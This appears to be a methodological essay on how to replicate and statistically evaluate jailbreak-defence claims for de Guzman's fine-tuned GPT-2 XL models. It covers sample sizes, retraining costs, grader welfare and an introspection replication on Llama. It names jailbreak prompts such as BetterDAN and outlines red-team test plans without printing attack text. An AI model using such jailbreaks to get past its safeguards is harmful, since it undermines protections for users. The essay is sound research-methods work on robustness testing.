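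These results are only indirect evidence about robustness scores. A program can check a maths answer, so the project avoided most of the disputes that arise when people grade harmful responses. Nobody was trying to make the models fail, either. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested finished models without retraining them, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between training runs of the same recipe. The re-tests of safety defences by Qi and colleagues are more directly relevant, but they covered only two defences.

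They recommend testing each model at the temperature where it performs best, which is fair when comparing maths ability but would be wrong for a safety test. Anyone who attacks an open model can choose the temperature, so a robustness test should include the setting at which the model does worst.

### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Before collecting any responses, the replicator should write down the smallest result that would still support the developer's claim. Whether the replication's 95% interval includes the original score is a poor criterion for success, because a very small test produces such a wide interval that it would nearly always include that score.

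Suppose the claim is that de Guzman's datasets make a model more robust than ordinary text would, and the replicator decides that the smallest gain that matters is 15 points. A measured gain of 25 points with a margin of error of 8 would support the claim, because the whole interval is above 15. A gain of 5 points with the same margin would count against it. A gain of 18 points would be inconclusive, and the replicator would need to test more prompts.

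The criterion for a successful replication must use the kind of test that the claim is about. In *Can RLLMv3′s ability to defend against jailbreaks be attributed to datasets containing...*, de Guzman also tested RLLMv7, the model trained in a different order, by asking it without a jailbreak whether it would kill humans. It defended 195 out of 200 times (97.5%), compared with 96.6% for the original model. Its answers to his 35 general questions were also almost identical to the original model's. By those tests RLLMv7 would have counted as a successful replication, although it scored 16.8 points lower on the BetterDAN jailbreak.

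#### How many prompts to use

To estimate a defence rate within a margin $E$, the replicator needs roughly

$$\text{prompts needed} \approx \left(\frac{1.96}{E}\right)^2 \times \left(\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the defence rate between prompts, $p$ is the expected defence rate and $m$ is the number of responses per prompt. The $\sigma^2$ term covers differences between prompts, and the other term in the brackets covers chance in the responses.

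De Guzman's four prompts suggest a $\sigma$ of about 0.17. For a margin of 10 points, with 20 responses per prompt and a defence rate of 68%,

$$\left(\frac{1.96}{0.10}\right)^2 \times \left(0.17^2 + \frac{0.68 \times 0.32}{20}\right) \approx 15.3$$

so the replicator needs 16 prompts and 320 responses. Other choices of $m$ give the same margin at different costs.

| Responses per prompt | Prompts needed | Total responses |
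|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 5 | 28 | 140 |
| 20 | 16 | 320 |
| 500 | 12 | 6,000 |

De Guzman collected 1,500 responses from three prompts. By the same formula, his margin of error for jailbreaks in general was about 19 points. Using 16 prompts would have halved that margin with about a fifth as many responses.

The estimate of $\sigma$ comes from only four prompts and could easily be too low. If the true value were 0.30, the replicator would need 39 prompts instead of 16, so using about 40 is safer.

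The formula also assumes that the prompts are a random sample. The replicator can list the types of jailbreak and harmful request that the claim covers, then pair them at random. Each jailbreak and each request should appear only once if possible. Sixteen prompts made from four jailbreaks and four requests would share many weaknesses, so they would provide less evidence than 16 separate ones. The replicator should also leave out any prompt the developer used during training.

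### A plan for the GPT-2 XL model

Most of the materials needed to repeat de Guzman's test seem to be available. His report, *GPT2XL_RLLMv3 vs. BetterDAN, AI Machiavelli & Oppo Jailbreaks*, which was online in August 2026, contains the three prompts in full. In November 2026, *Unlocking Ethical AI and Improving Jailbreak Defenses* still linked to the datasets, code and a demonstration page. In March 2026, Hugging Face still showed the collection that holds the ten checkpoints.

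Before using the weights, a replicator needs to check that they haven't changed since the report. On migueldeguzmandev's *GPT2XL_RLLMv3-Assist* page, the first seven checkpoints were last updated in February 2025, a year after the report. The update may have been harmless, since a Hugging Face program added a copy of the weights in another file format to migueldeguzmandev's *GPT2XL_RLLMv10-6* at about that time. The version history should show whether the original weights changed.

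The GPT2XL_RLLMv10-6 page is also a useful backup. In March 2025 it held a training script, a dataset and weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse them. According to *RLLMv10 experiment*, de Guzman changed only the first dataset for that model, so the dataset on this page should match the original model's sixth dataset.

The main missing item is the set of 1,500 responses behind the 67.8%, which de Guzman doesn't appear to have released. With that exception, a replicator could start straight away:

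1. **Re-grade.** Ask de Guzman for the 1,500 responses. In the meantime, grade the 200 responses that RLLMv7 gave to the reworded Oppo prompt, which he did release. He counted 29 defences, so a second grader can see how strict he was.
2. **Re-run.** Collect 500 responses to each of the three original prompts at a temperature of 0.70. Then repeat the test without the name "Aligned AI", in case the name cues the model to refuse.
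3. **Use new prompts.** Send 40 new prompts, 20 times each, to the finished model, the original GPT-2 XL and two controls, one trained on ordinary text and one on only the three question-and-answer datasets. This gives 3,200 responses. Add harmless requests in the same jailbreak formats.
4. **Retrain.** Train five models on the released data with new seeds, and five ordinary-text controls. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average of five models has a margin of about 5 points.
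5. **Rebuild.** Write new datasets only if the retrained models clearly beat the controls.

Testing the seventh checkpoint as well takes little extra work at the third level. By then the model has trained on all the stories but none of the questions and answers. If it already resists the new prompts, the stories probably contribute to that resistance by themselves.

Retraining needs less computing than one might expect. The dataset on the GPT2XL_RLLMv10-6 page is 1.78 megabytes, or roughly 450,000 tokens. If the other nine are about as large, the rule of six operations for each weight and token gives

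$$6 \times (1.5 \times 10^{9}) \times (4.5 \times 10^{6}) \approx 4 \times 10^{16}$$

operations for one pass through all ten. A rented graphics card that manages $3 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second would take about 22 minutes. Five models with ten passes each would take about 19 hours, and five controls would take the same again. De Guzman's code should show how many passes he really used.

Rebuilding the datasets would be much harder because the written descriptions are so brief. *Unlocking Ethical AI* describes the fourth and fifth datasets only as ethical dilemmas that an AI resolves by integrating "feminine" and "masculine" traits. Two people working from that line would write very different stories. De Guzman's first dataset alone contained 500 stories, so rebuilding would also take a lot of writing, even with a language model.

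#### Grading without harming the graders

An automatic grader can label all 3,200 responses. To correct its results, the replicator needs two blind raters to label only 50 flagged and 50 unflagged responses from each of the four models. At 30 seconds per response, these 400 responses would take each rater about three hours and 20 minutes. The grading rule needs a separate label for rambling or irrelevant answers, which are common with GPT-2 XL.

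The raters will also need protection. De Guzman, who felt sick after reading his models' responses, wrote that a psychologist friend had told him the effects of reading harmful text can build up. The replicator should describe the material honestly before anyone agrees to read it. Sessions should be short, perhaps 50 responses each, and raters should be able to skip a response or stop without giving a reason. The replicator can also avoid the most graphic requests, unless the claim specifically covers them.

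### When a replication fails

A failed replication may mean that the original result was wrong, that the replicator did something differently, or that the result is real but applies more narrowly than people thought. A 2026 experiment on introspection in language models shows how hard it can be to tell these explanations apart.

Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that some of the company's models could sometimes notice a concept that he inserted into their internal activity. He added a pattern representing the concept partway through the network, then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. To pass, the model had to say that it noticed something, name the concept, do so immediately and remain coherent. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed about 20% of the time at the best settings.

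An independent researcher then tried the test on Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, using two of Lindsey's concepts and five injection strengths. The model passed none of the 400 trials. With weak injections it wrote coherent text that didn't mention the concept, and with strong ones it named the concept but wrote nonsense. It also reported no injected thoughts in 80 trials where there was nothing to detect.

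Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The researcher ran 20 trials at each combination of settings, and a model with a 20% chance of passing each trial would fail all 20 only about 1% of the time. The researcher also tried other layers of the network and finer steps in strength, and got the same result.

The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular training. But the experiment differed from the original in other ways. To save money, the researcher used a compressed version of Llama's weights, which may have disrupted the patterns that the test relies on. The injection software was probably different too, and Lindsey had tested many more concepts. Llama might also detect the concept internally without reporting it, since other research suggests that training can suppress such reports.

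Under any of these explanations, Lindsey could still be right about Claude, because the researcher tested a different model. The failure is evidence against the broader claim that any large model with this general kind of training can introspect. Repeating the test with the uncompressed weights would give stronger evidence.

The same problem would arise if someone applied de Guzman's datasets to a newer model and found no improvement. The method might work only on GPT-2 XL, or the replicator might have chosen the wrong training settings. Either way, the original 67.8% could be correct. This is a good reason to go through the five levels in order. A replicator who has already matched the published score with the released checkpoint knows that their prompts, software and grading work, so they can look for the cause of a later failure in the new prompts or the new training.

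### How to settle a disagreement

If a developer and a replicator get different scores, they should first grade each other's responses. Suppose the developer reports a defence rate of 68% and the replicator finds 45%. Swapping responses might give these results:

| | Developer's responses | Replicator's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's grading | 68% | 66% |
| Replicator's grading | 47% | 45% |

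In this invented example, the score falls by 21 points when the grader changes but by only two when the responses change. So the two graders disagree about what counts as a defence, and collecting more responses wouldn't resolve that. They could give a third person the responses they graded differently, without saying who gave which label.

If the difference in scores came from the responses instead, the two people should compare their setups and change one thing at a time, starting with the checkpoint and the prompt format. They could then test the sampling settings, the software and the hardware.

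Sometimes two teams follow nearly the same procedure and still disagree. Huidrom and Belz examined three studies in which people had rated computer-written text. Two teams had repeated each study under closely matched conditions, and each time one confirmed the original result while the other contradicted it. Huidrom and Belz gave the same rating tasks to groups of language models. The models' ratings agreed strongly with one another and supported the findings of the team that had confirmed the original result.

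This is a low-effort way to choose which result to check first, but it shouldn't replace the check. One of the three studies compared only three text-writing systems, so a strong correlation could easily arise by chance. Language models can also agree because they make the same mistakes, as the graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often did with jailbreak responses.

A joint test is a better way to decide. The developer and the replicator can agree on a new set of prompts, a grading rule and a success criterion, and each can write down beforehand what result would change their mind. A third person then runs the test and arranges blind grading. If they still disagree, they should publish both scores with all the responses, and the developer should link to the replication from the model's download page.
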